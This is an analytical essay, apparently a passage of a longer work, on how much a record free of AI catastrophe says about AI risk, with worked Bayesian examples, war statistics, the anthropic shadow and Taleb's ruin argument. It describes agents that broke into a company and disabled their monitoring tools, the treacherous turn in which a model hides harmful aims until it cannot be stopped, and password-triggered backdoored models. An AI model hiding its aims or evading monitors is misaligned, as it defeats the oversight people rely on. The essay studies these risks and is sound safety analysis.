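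In 2023 the AI systems in wide use were mostly chatbots that wrote text for people to read. Their inability to cause a catastrophe almost completely explained why none had happened. Inability explains less by late 2026, because hundreds of agents have worked together to break into an outside company, and others have disabled the tools that monitored them. An AI system would need these abilities, among others, to escape human control. But agents have not shown that they could keep going once people responded, for instance by running copies of themselves on computers that nobody could find and switch off, or by obtaining money and equipment for months without help.

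In 2023, "they can't do anything yet" was an adequate explanation for the clean record. It no longer is, so anyone who still attributes the record to inability should name the missing ability. A catastrophe may still require much more capability than a break-in, and a system could become able to cause one through hacking, for example, well before it could do so by another route.

If the systems have already passed the threshold, they did so recently, so the informative part of the record is short. Suppose that in the example they crossed it six months ago and that the yearly risk above it is 20%. A clean half-year then has a probability of 89% under later danger, and the total probability of danger is 52% instead of 55%. Lowering it from 55% to 20% would take about seven clean years above the threshold.

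AI systems might never stay at one level of ability long enough to accumulate those years. Bengio points out that one AI system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which would multiply the research workforce at once. He thinks AI could then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in only months. That would leave people little time to build up a record with systems that were only slightly dangerous. Slower progress would give them more time, and a clean record could start to provide meaningful evidence of safety.

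### Systems that behave well while they are weak

A system might also behave well to hide its aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the *treacherous turn*. Suppose that training has given an AI system aims that conflict with those of its developers, and that the system knows people are watching it and would retrain it or switch it off if they learned what it wanted. While it is weak, behaving well is the best way to pursue its aims. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to behave well, even though its aims have not changed.

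If a system hides harmful aims while it is weak, its good behaviour during that time is about as probable as that of a system with harmless aims, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. A developer can easily build a crude version by training a model to answer normally until a certain password appears in its instructions and to behave quite differently afterwards. No number of ordinary conversations would distinguish it from a normal model.

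Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can test and correct their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. At some point developers will apply those methods to a system that is strong enough to do so, and the methods have to work on that *first critical try*, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers normally make a new technology safe by studying its failures, but here they can study only the failures of weaker systems. Applying those lessons to the stronger system requires something like the assumption that a new model is no worse than the old one, and that assumption is hardest to support at this step.

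The usual reply is that there may be no single leap, since abilities grow unevenly and developers release many models a year. A training method that works on systems about as capable as people would be valuable even if it failed later, because those systems could help find a better one. On this view, it matters a great deal where present methods stop working, and each more capable model they work on is modestly good news. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system able to help with the problem can also mislead the people it is helping. The dispute depends on whether people can check that help, which a record without catastrophes does not settle.

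Dangerous systems would cause no catastrophe if they were unable to or if they were hiding their aims, but these two cases should differ in lesser incidents. A system with bad aims that is weak, or that doesn't realise people are watching, should make clumsy attempts and get caught, while one that is hiding its aims should avoid such attempts. Suppose the 45.4% probability of later danger is split equally between the two cases. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing some small unauthorised act in the next few months is 20% if there is no danger (harmless systems also make mistakes), 60% under steady danger, 60% if the systems are weak and clumsy, and 10% if they are hiding their aims.

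| Hypothesis | After four clean years | If a small unauthorised act then occurs | If none occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No danger | 45% | 30% | 52% |
| Steady danger | 9% | 18% | 5% |
| Later danger, systems now weak and clumsy | 23% | 45% | 13% |
| Later danger, systems now hiding their aims | 23% | 7% | 29% |
| Total danger | 55% | 70% | 48% |

An incident raises the total probability of danger but counts heavily against concealment. A period of perfect behaviour lowers that total but makes concealment more likely. A treacherous turn in progress is the hypothesis that fits the 2026 break-ins worst, because a system biding its time would be unlikely to break into a well-known company and get caught. However, the table treats all AI systems as alike, and one clumsy model does not show that a different, more capable one is hiding nothing.

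A system could have concealed its misbehavior completely from the start only if it had become good at hiding before it became good enough at anything else to cause visible trouble. Anthropic uses a version of this argument when it says that clumsier failures would probably have come first.

### Warren and the missing sabotage

On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren testified to a congressional committee in San Francisco. He feared that some Japanese-Americans formed a *fifth column*, a group secretly working for an enemy from inside the country. There had been no sabotage in California. The transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, records that Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought the enemy had planned sabotage to coincide with an attack. The committee's chairman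 suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves early, and Warren agreed.

Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* made the Warren case famous among people who write about AI risk. The essay takes its account from a textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, which describes Warren as governor and has a questioner bring up the lack of sabotage. Warren was actually attorney general, and he brought it up himself. These errors don't affect Yudkowsky's criticism that the lack of sabotage had to make a fifth column less probable.

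A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a later discussion of the essay, considers three possibilities: no fifth column, an active one and one that is lying low. As in the AI example, quiet is evidence against an active fifth column but barely changes the odds between "none" and "lying low". Those odds therefore depend almost entirely on how probable each was beforehand. The commenter thinks "none" was clearly more probable.

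Part of what Warren told the committee was sound. If there was a fifth column, the quiet did make it more likely that the fifth column was waiting. With the numbers from the AI example, the share of the danger that lies in the future rises from 67% to 83%. For someone already sure that there is an enemy, quiet is limited confirmation of a hidden plan, but it gives no reason to be sure that there is an enemy. John DeWitt, the general in command on the West Coast, claimed more than the evidence supported. In his recommendation, excerpted in Digital History's *Personal Justice Denied*, he called the lack of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come.

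Warren also offered other evidence, including maps showing Japanese-owned or Japanese-occupied land near airfields, factories and power lines. He argued that the Axis powers had used fifth columns everywhere else. He also told the committee that no Japanese resident had ever given information about disloyalty to any of about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs, which he found almost unbelievable.

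Better-informed people read the situation differently. The National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, an official history of the decision to remove Japanese-Americans from the coast, describes three sources of intelligence that reached the government. All three reported only a very limited risk, and none recommended mass removal. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, estimated that the whole country had about 3,500 possible saboteurs and spies, and thought the authorities could identify them individually. He also had an effective network of Japanese-American informants, which he shared with the FBI. Ringle and the FBI therefore had information that Warren's sheriffs never received.

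If Japanese-Americans were waiting to support an attack, they should have supported the one on Pearl Harbor. The Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, told reporters that they had, and newspapers repeated his claim in headlines. He was wrong. The FBI's chief agent in Hawaii testified that no sabotage took place during the raid. Curtis Munson, who gathered intelligence for the president, rightly wrote that an attack is the real test. The absence of sabotage in Hawaii was much better evidence than the quiet in California, because a waiting fifth column was supposed to act during an attack. The government still forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

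Suspecting an AI system with a clean record can be reasonable, since fifth columns have existed and a misaligned system that hides its aims is possible. But the suspicion has to rest on the prior probability of hidden misalignment or on evidence other than the clean record. That evidence might be a good theoretical account of why training would produce misaligned aims, or experiments that show how well models can conceal things. Anthropic's tests of how discreetly Opus 4.6 could work are evidence of the second kind, though they don't show whether the model has anything to hide.

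A clean record cannot favour a hidden schemer over a harmless system, with one exception, shown in the last column of the previous table. A harmless system makes mistakes, and a careful schemer might make fewer, so a record free of small mistakes favours the schemer very slightly. This is why the odds of a hidden schemer against no danger rise in that column from 1:2 to about 1:1.8. The exception can't apply to catastrophes, since a harmless system never causes one.

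### Pessimistic predictions that failed

People can already check what some pessimistic theories imply about AI systems well below the threshold. The best-documented dispute concerns MIRI, whose writers had argued since the 2000s that aligning a powerful AI with human wishes would be extremely hard.

Yudkowsky and Soares often argued that human values are too complicated to write down. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and the genie flinging her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI.

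In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, counted against this view because it usually did what people meant, not just what they literally typed, and gave sensible answers to moral questions. By Barnett's account, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that critics had misunderstood them. They said they had never doubted that an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

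Barnett agrees that MIRI never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone. His argument concerns what MIRI called the *value identification problem*, which falls between understanding values and caring about them. The problem was to obtain an explicit function that people could consult to learn how good or bad any outcome was. An AI that understood human values might not provide this, because it could lie about them or keep silent. Barnett quotes MIRI's papers and talks to show that its writers expected this to be hard as well. He argues that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes on request about as well as an ordinary person, so that part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected.

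He seems right about this, and Bensinger conceded part of it. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general, and he called this an update to some of their models. MIRI's supporters can still reply that judgement as good as an ordinary person's is enough for a weak system but not for a very powerful one, which would search much harder for outcomes that score well and would find the places where the function is wrong. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than the lesson of the broom story, in which a broom with no great intelligence overflowed a cauldron.

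The same kind of argument applies to other predictions. Developers now have models judge their own answers against written principles and train them on the results. This works tolerably well, although people expected that an AI's reasoning about its own conduct would need deep theoretical work before anyone could use it safely. Present models also do not look much like systems whose skills all serve a single goal, which some theorists thought training on many tasks would naturally produce. These outcomes should lower our confidence in theories that gave them a low probability, relative to theories that gave them a high one.

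How much the sight of helpful models lowers a person's estimate of danger depends on how much of their worry rested on the belief that models could not be made to follow ordinary intentions. Consider again the person who gives later danger 45% after four clean years, and suppose that 15 of those points came from this belief. Suppose also that the belief gave today's helpful models a one-in-five chance, while every other hypothesis made them nearly certain. Seeing helpful models cuts the 15 points to about 3. The total probability of danger falls from 55% to 48%, slightly more than it fell over the four years without a catastrophe. Everyday good behaviour can therefore be better evidence than the clean record, but only against theories that predicted bad behaviour.

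Models have not always behaved well either. In early 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI traced to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that some of them also became deceptive and hostile in unrelated conversations. Pessimists see such results as support for the broader prediction that training will keep producing behaviour nobody intended. Optimists note that the behaviour resembles familiar human vices more than anything alien, and that a little further training often removes it.

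### Arguing from what nobody has seen

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) reviews the traditional argument for catastrophe, in which an AI improves itself, becomes vastly more intelligent than people and turns out to have lethal aims. Sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good first described such an "intelligence explosion", El Louadi writes, nobody has observed any of its stages. He thinks this calls for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near term.

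The sixty years without an intelligence explosion add very little evidence of safety. For most of that time no computer could hold a conversation, and everyone who believed Good's argument expected no explosion from such machines. They were decades below the threshold, so no explosion was equally likely whether or not the argument was right, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

El Louadi does respond to the idea of a threshold. He points out that AI models have improved smoothly as developers used more computing power. He also calculates that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Smooth progress is some evidence against theories that require a jump in ability, but not against a threshold, because steadily improving models can still cross one. The gains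 on MMLU fell partly because a model that already answers most questions correctly has few points left to gain. El Louadi's claim in November 2025 that no system had shown autonomous strategic behaviour is also harder to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months. Two years later, David Shapiro, a writer and former participant in the AI safety movement, observed in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* that the pause never took place and that "nothing bad happened either". This is a fair point against anyone who expected a disaster by 2025. For someone who had given a disaster a 2% chance by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.98, so its absence should barely change their view.

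Shapiro also reports that he found it easy to give models whatever values he wanted, which is evidence against theories on which values are hard to instil, for the reasons Barnett gives. He adds that Claude and ChatGPT say they care about human life when asked, but this is nearly worthless as evidence against a treacherous turn, since a system hiding its aims would give the same answer. Shapiro dismisses the treacherous turn as the idea that an AI will wake up one day and change its mind. His objection doesn't address Bostrom's version, in which the AI has been hiding its aims.

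The saying in Shapiro's title is about priors. If later danger began with a 1% probability, four years without evidence for it leave the probability at about 1%, and it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before taking the danger more seriously. But someone who starts at 1% disbelieves in later danger because they found the arguments for it weak, and they should give that as their reason rather than the quiet years. Bengio instead wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. His reason is the size of the stakes, which affects what people should do but not how probable the danger is.

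### What would count against each view

Pessimists reply that they expected AI to look fine until it suddenly did not. Their critics object that a theory which allows anything to happen before the end cannot be refuted until it is too late. If optimists stake their theory on definite predictions that come true, while pessimists make none, the optimists' theory should gain credence.

The objection holds for theories that make predictions about the same outcomes. A forecaster who gives each of ten outcomes a 10% chance does worse than one who gave 80% to the outcome that occurred. The objection fails where the pessimist definitely forecast good behaviour for now, because both sides then predicted the same thing and neither gains. It also fails where the theory is about something else, as a theory of chess does not lose credit for not covering Go. Much therefore depends on whether a pessimist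 forecast the good years in advance or only explained them afterwards. Some pessimists did expect present training methods to seem to work for a long time, but few of them wrote down at what level of ability the methods would fail, so it is hard to give them credit or blame.

The threshold can also become an excuse to dismiss clean years, if someone says every year that it lies just ahead and never states how likely AI was to have crossed it by now. Suppose that in 2022 the person with a 40% prior for later danger had been unsure when AI would cross the threshold. They split the 40% into 10 points on AI already being over it, 10 on a crossing after two years, and 20 on a crossing after 2026, with a yearly risk of 20% after the crossing. Four clean years lower their total probability of danger from 60% to 49%, compared with 55% for the person who was certain that the threshold lay in the future.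 Most people were unsure about the threshold, so they should update more than someone who was certain.

The prediction that danger will come later is therefore testable in principle. Pessimists who make it should lower their estimates of the danger if AI systems pass a level of ability that they named beforehand and several years go by without a catastrophe. They should do so sooner if models behave well when they have a real opportunity to do harm and good reason to believe that nobody would find out. Reliable methods for reading a model's aims from its internal workings would help most, since a hidden aim would have to show up there. For now, Bengio notes, what a model has learned is so complex and opaque that it is difficult to rule out hidden intentions.

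Optimists also need to say what evidence would count against their view. If present training methods make AI systems safe, misbehaviour should become rarer and milder as the systems improve, and models should act the same whether or not they think someone is watching. A model that behaved well only under observation would be strong evidence against the optimists' view. So would serious unauthorised acts that became more frequent with each generation of models, despite developers' attempts to stop them. An optimist who would explain such a trend as a series of misconfigured tests is in the same position as a pessimist who always says the threshold is just ahead.

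## Rare large losses and records kept only by survivors

A clean record is evidence about how often catastrophes happen. The expected harm from AI also depends on how large the losses would be, and a long list of small losses can be a poor guide to the size of large ones. The worst losses might also leave nobody alive to record them.

### Thin and fat tails

The *tail* of a distribution of losses covers the rarest and largest ones. A tail is thin if those losses add little to the total, and *fat* if they make up much of it. Human height has a thin tail. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans with their current average height, about 1.7 metres, but with a fat tail. Some 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them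 in random order would see long runs of tiny people, and would badly underestimate the average until they measured a giant.

A simple formula makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1, and the probability that a loss X is greater than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a).

This is a *power law* with tail exponent a. If a = 3, losses at least twice as large are eight times as rare, but if a = 1.1, they are only about twice as rare.

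Losses above some size K contribute

∫ x · a x^(−a−1) dx = [a/(a − 1)] × K^(1−a)

to the expected loss, with the integral running from K to infinity and a greater than 1. Setting K to 1 gives the whole expected loss, a/(a − 1). The share that comes from losses above K is therefore K^(1−a).

Now suppose someone has recorded 1,000 losses. The largest is typically close to the size that one loss in 1,000 exceeds, which is 1,000^(1/a).

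| | a = 3 | a = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical largest of 1,000 losses | 10 | 534 |
| Share of expected loss that lies beyond it | 1% | 53% |
| True expected loss | 1.5 | 11 |
| Average in a record with nothing larger | 1.5 | 5 |

With a = 1.1, more than half of the expected harm comes from losses larger than any in the record. The average past harm is then less than half of the expected harm, even if the record is complete and accurate. Reducing the share that comes from losses larger than any recorded to 10% would take a record of about 100 billion losses, compared with about 32 if a = 3.

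### Why the likelihood ratio survives

A clean record is evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe even where losses have fat tails, though some people conclude that it is worthless there. If we define a catastrophe as any loss above a certain size, each year either contains one or doesn't, so the earlier formula for a constant risk applies. Four clean years are 1.52 times as likely with no risk as with a 10% annual risk, whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or a billion. Expected harm is the rate of catastrophes multiplied by their average size, and clean years lower our estimate of the rate but give us little information about the size.

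Extrapolating from small losses to large ones fails when the distribution of losses has a fat tail. Suppose a company has recorded the losses from a thousand minor AI incidents and wants to know the chance that the next thousand will include a loss at least ten times the typical maximum for a thousand incidents. If the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−a), that chance is 0.1% when a = 3 and nearly 8% when a = 1.1.

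Even those figures assume that the same power law holds far beyond the largest recorded loss, and records of small losses cannot confirm that. A catastrophe might come about in a way that no minor incident does, in which case the sizes of the minor incidents would be neither reassuring nor alarming evidence about it.

The claim that AI harms have a fat tail is an assumption. The best argument for it is that one flaw can act through many copies of a system at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Clauset notes that other harms that can spread or reinforce themselves, including forest fires, riots and terrorist attacks, roughly follow power laws. But most AI mistakes are wrong answers or faulty programs that affect one user, and a tally of those might look quite thin-tailed.

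We can't tell from the known incidents whether the distribution of losses has a fat tail. The incidents are few, the largest attract the most attention, and their sizes are given in units that are hard to add up, such as files read, organisations entered and websites altered. None is a catastrophe, so there is no data on the part of the tail at issue. It seems sensible to plan for a fat tail, but anyone who argues from one should say that they are assuming it.

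### Has the risk of a great war fallen since 1945?

Researchers have had a similar argument about war, where there is far more data. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of many kinds has declined over history. One chapter covers the "Long Peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the period since 1945, in which great powers and rich countries have almost stopped fighting one another. Taleb objected that a few peaceful decades are no evidence of lower risk when the wars that matter are rare and enormous.

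Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, nearly all of them wars with more than 3,000 deaths. The distribution of death tolls has an extremely fat tail. Their later paper, *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, gives a median of 40,000 deaths per conflict and an average of about 1.07 million. The Second World War, with roughly 73 million deaths, accounts for about 12% of the total.

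Cirillo and Taleb estimate a tail exponent of about 0.67 for war deaths, and for any exponent of 1 or less the expected loss is infinite. But a war can't kill more people than are alive, so the true expected loss must be finite. They therefore transform the death tolls so that the world's population maps to infinity, fit a fat-tailed distribution, and convert the result back. For wars with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, this gives an expected toll of 37 million, compared with a recorded average of 18 million. With other minimum death tolls, the estimate is 1.85 to 2.9 times the recorded average.

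They also measured the time between large wars, this time without scaling the deaths to today's population.

| Deaths | Average wait between wars | Average deviation from that wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million or more | 34 years | 48 years |
| 5 million or more | 93 years | 114 years |
| 10 million or more | 133 years | 137 years |
| 20 million or more | 247 years | 261 years |
| 50 million or more | 346 years | 326 years |

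Sixty years had passed without a war that killed 5 million people. Since such wars came 93 years apart on average, and very irregularly, Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data did not show whether the risk had changed. They point out that the historian Henry Thomas Buckle announced the decline of war in 1858, after nearly forty years of peace in Europe and before the bloodiest century in history.

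Their conclusion is nearly right, but a likelihood ratio is more exact. If such wars arrive at a constant rate of one every 93 years, the chance of none in sixty years is e^(−60/93), or 52%. The quiet decades are therefore 1.9 times as likely if these wars have stopped, and 1.4 times as likely if they have become half as frequent. The gaps between wars have been more irregular than a constant rate would produce, so these ratios are rough, but they are still above 1. Cirillo later wrote, in the part of *Forecasting* (2020) on war, that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically", which is too strong, because they are weak evidence that such wars have become rarer.

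### How much longer the peace would have to last

Clauset, a computer scientist, used a smaller and more reliable dataset, the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625.

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
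| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became half as frequent after 1939, and Clauset tested how often chance alone would produce such a lull. He simulated many histories in which the risk never changes, keeping the date of every war and giving each one a size drawn at random from all 95. Of these histories, 62% contain a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Under the same constant risk, the chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War is 43% per century.

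Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, then extended the simulations into the future, assuming that real large wars would keep occurring every 12.8 years. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Even with no large wars after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a model that also included who fought and why might shorten the wait.

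The 62% is the chance that such a lull appears somewhere in 181 years, which is the right figure for someone who asks about the lull only after noticing it. Someone who had predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would prevent great wars should look at the years after 1945 in particular. If large wars had continued at the earlier rate, about ten would have begun between 1940 and 2003. Five began, which is between five and six times as likely if the rate had halved than if it had stayed the same.

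This ratio overstates the evidence for a change since 1945, because the earlier period ended with 26 exceptionally violent years and because "halved" is a hypothesis that fits what we already know happened. It still shows how a pattern can fail a significance test and be evidence. Clauset says that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test, which is partly why the wait is so long. The trial of two treatments with only 100 patients had the same weakness in a more extreme form. Clauset claims only that any change since 1945 was not dramatic.

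Other statisticians think the record of wars already shows a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) examined 95 wars with a method that searches for the date when the distribution of battle deaths is most likely to have changed. They found evidence of a change for the better, most likely in 1950. Hjort told the University of Oslo research magazine Apollon that it could also have been in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Mathematicians at the University of York used a different method and put the changes in the 1830s and within about the past 30 years. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) describes another test, by Spagat and van Weezel, which found a difference between earlier and later wars for some definitions of a large war. The result therefore depends on the method, the definition of a large war and the dates compared.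 For AI we have only four years of records, and no past catastrophes from which to estimate a waiting time.

### Pinker's reply

Pinker thinks Taleb attacked a claim he never made. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, which replies to an earlier essay by Taleb and not to the 2015 paper, he says the Long Peace is a fact about the past, and that his book repeatedly denies that great wars have become impossible. His argument that the risk has fallen also uses evidence beyond the absence of great wars. Rich countries have cut conscription and the share of income they spend on their armed forces, they no longer plan wars against one another, and conquest of territory had almost disappeared when he wrote. Scholars had noted many of these changes decades earlier, so nobody invented them to explain a long run of luck.

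This is the right kind of argument because its reasons for thinking the risk is low don't depend on counting years. It is also testable, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakened the part about conquest.

Pinker grants that the worst possible war has become more destructive, but says that war can still become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb reply in their paper for historians that this is incoherent, because under a fat tail the worst cases largely determine the average. Both are partly right. If wars become half as frequent and three times as deadly, the chance of war falls but the expected number of deaths rises by half. Pinker's claim is coherent as long as it is about frequency, and he declines to say that the world is "safer" overall. Similarly, one could say that four clean years have made an AI catastrophe somewhat less probable, while more capable systems have made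 the worst possible one larger.

### Everyone who can look sees a clean record

Cirillo and Taleb mention another difficulty with the record of war. If a nuclear war in 1960 had killed everyone, nobody would now be discussing the Long Peace. This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises when only people the event has not killed can examine the evidence. If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, every observer who checks the record finds it clean, however dangerous the world is.

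Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, work out what this does to estimates of natural disasters. They consider an enormous volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Let P be the probability of such an eruption in a given period of the past, and Q the probability that our ancestors survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that it happened is

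PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose P is 50% and Q is 10%. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have the eruption, and observers later appear on only 50 of those. They appear on all 500 planets without one. That makes 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from the frequency in their own records would put it at 9%, when it is really 50%. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the two, 5.5 here, the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that history can't justify any confidence in estimates for events that would certainly destroy humanity. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the range of possible disasters that our own existence hides from us.

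### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty expert marksmen miss. His survival is overwhelming evidence that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed the alternative. If each marksman who aims at him misses one time in ten, the chance that all fifty miss is 10^(−50), whereas it is close to 1 if they had agreed to spare him. The prisoner could argue that his survival needs no explanation, since he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him, but hardly anyone finds that convincing.

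Critics of the anthropic shadow, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, hold that survival counts as evidence about extinction risks too. In an example with 1,000 worlds, half have no risk and half have a 10% yearly risk of an event that kills everyone. After four years, people are alive in all 500 safe worlds and in 328 of the risky ones. Everyone alive has a clean record, but only 328 of the 828 surviving worlds, or 39.6%, are risky. The earlier calculation for four clean years gave the same figure without considering who would be left to observe them.

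The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* shows exactly where the two sides part. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each of N periods, and β the chance that a disaster leaves no observers. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

[N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k.

The last factor does not contain α, so it cancels when we compare two values of α. The evidence about how often disasters occur is therefore the same however lethal they are. The shadow appears only if we treat our existence as given beforehand. We must then divide by the probability that observers exist at all, (1 − αβ)^N, which does depend on α. When k = 0 and β = 1, everything cancels, and the clean record provides no evidence about α.

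The table applies both treatments to four clean years, comparing no risk with a risk of 10% a year.

| Chance that a catastrophe leaves no observers | Likelihood ratio for "no risk" if survival counts as evidence | Likelihood ratio if we take survival as given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| 100% | 1.52 | 1 |

For AI since 2022, the middle column seems right. People alive in 2022 could assign probabilities to the risk and to their own survival in advance, as the prisoner could before the shots. Someone who gave the 10% risk even odds in 2022 expected a 17.2% chance of extinction within four years, which could happen only if the risk was real. Because the expected change in belief must be zero, survival has to lower the probability of that risk, in this case from 50% to 39.6%.

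The geological past is a harder case because none of us existed before Toba erupted to hold a prior, and philosophers disagree about whether the mere existence of observers is evidence about the world they live in. The figure of 5.5 correctly describes the records of survivors on planets where the risk is known to be 50%. But dangerous planets produce fewer survivors than safe ones, so survivors who do not know how dangerous their planet is have some reason to think it is safe.

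### Which catastrophes leave no one to record them

The effect matters most for hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid the problem. Astronomers can count asteroids near Earth and watch stars explode in other galaxies, whether or not such events have affected this planet.

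Their most extreme example is the worry among some physicists that a collision in a particle accelerator might make empty space collapse into a different state and destroy the Earth. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would have survived to observe any other outcome. Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the age of the Earth. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, and Ćirković and colleagues report that this puts the rate of such disasters in our galaxy below one in a billion per year.

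*Anthropic Shadow* lists AI among human-made risks, but it analyzes natural ones, which have a long past to examine. With AI, the shadow could hide only a catastrophe that killed everyone or left nobody able to keep records. People would survive to report one that killed a tenth of humanity, and they could also live through an irreversible loss of control. Contained precursors, such as the break-ins of 2026, leave all their witnesses alive. Even someone who takes survival as given and thinks half of all AI catastrophes would leave no observers should count the four clean years as evidence, with a ratio of 1.24 instead of 1.52.

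## Taleb's rule against ruin and the objection that it would block every new technology

Four years without a catastrophe multiply the odds of "no risk" against a 10% yearly risk by about 1.5. Taleb thinks updates of this size should not affect the decision when the worst outcome is worldwide and irreversible. He made this argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) with the philosopher Rupert Read and Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who work on mathematics and complex systems. They were mainly arguing against genetically modified crops, but the argument is general enough to apply to AI.

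### Harm and ruin

Governments had already adopted a precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule for fewer cases. If people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. The rule applies only to *ruin*, a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover, such as a gambler losing all his money or a species going extinct. For smaller harms, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals.

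Part of their case is that small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin at some point in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. Each exposure looks reasonable by itself, and the argument for taking the first one works equally well for the next. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

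That conclusion assumes that the risk is real and does not shrink. If p starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves after every exposure, the total risk stays below 1 in 5,000 forever. If a technology has only a 10% chance of carrying any risk of ruin, the probability of ruin approaches 10% over a very long time, not 100%. The argument is strongest against a known risk that people intend to keep taking indefinitely, and weaker when they are unsure whether the risk exists.

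Taleb and colleagues also argue from the size of the loss. They measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts, so they count permanent destruction as infinite harm. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

They decide when the rule applies by asking whether the harm stays local or can spread through the whole system, and whether the losses have a fat tail.

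| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin tails | I: safe | II: safe, but calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

### Potatoes, Russian roulette and sample size

In a section of the paper titled "Invalid Empirical Arguments Against Ruin", Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that we can ignore ruin because experience so far has given no evidence of it. They are right, because the first direct evidence of ruin would come too late to use. But a clean record can make ruin less probable without making it safe to ignore.

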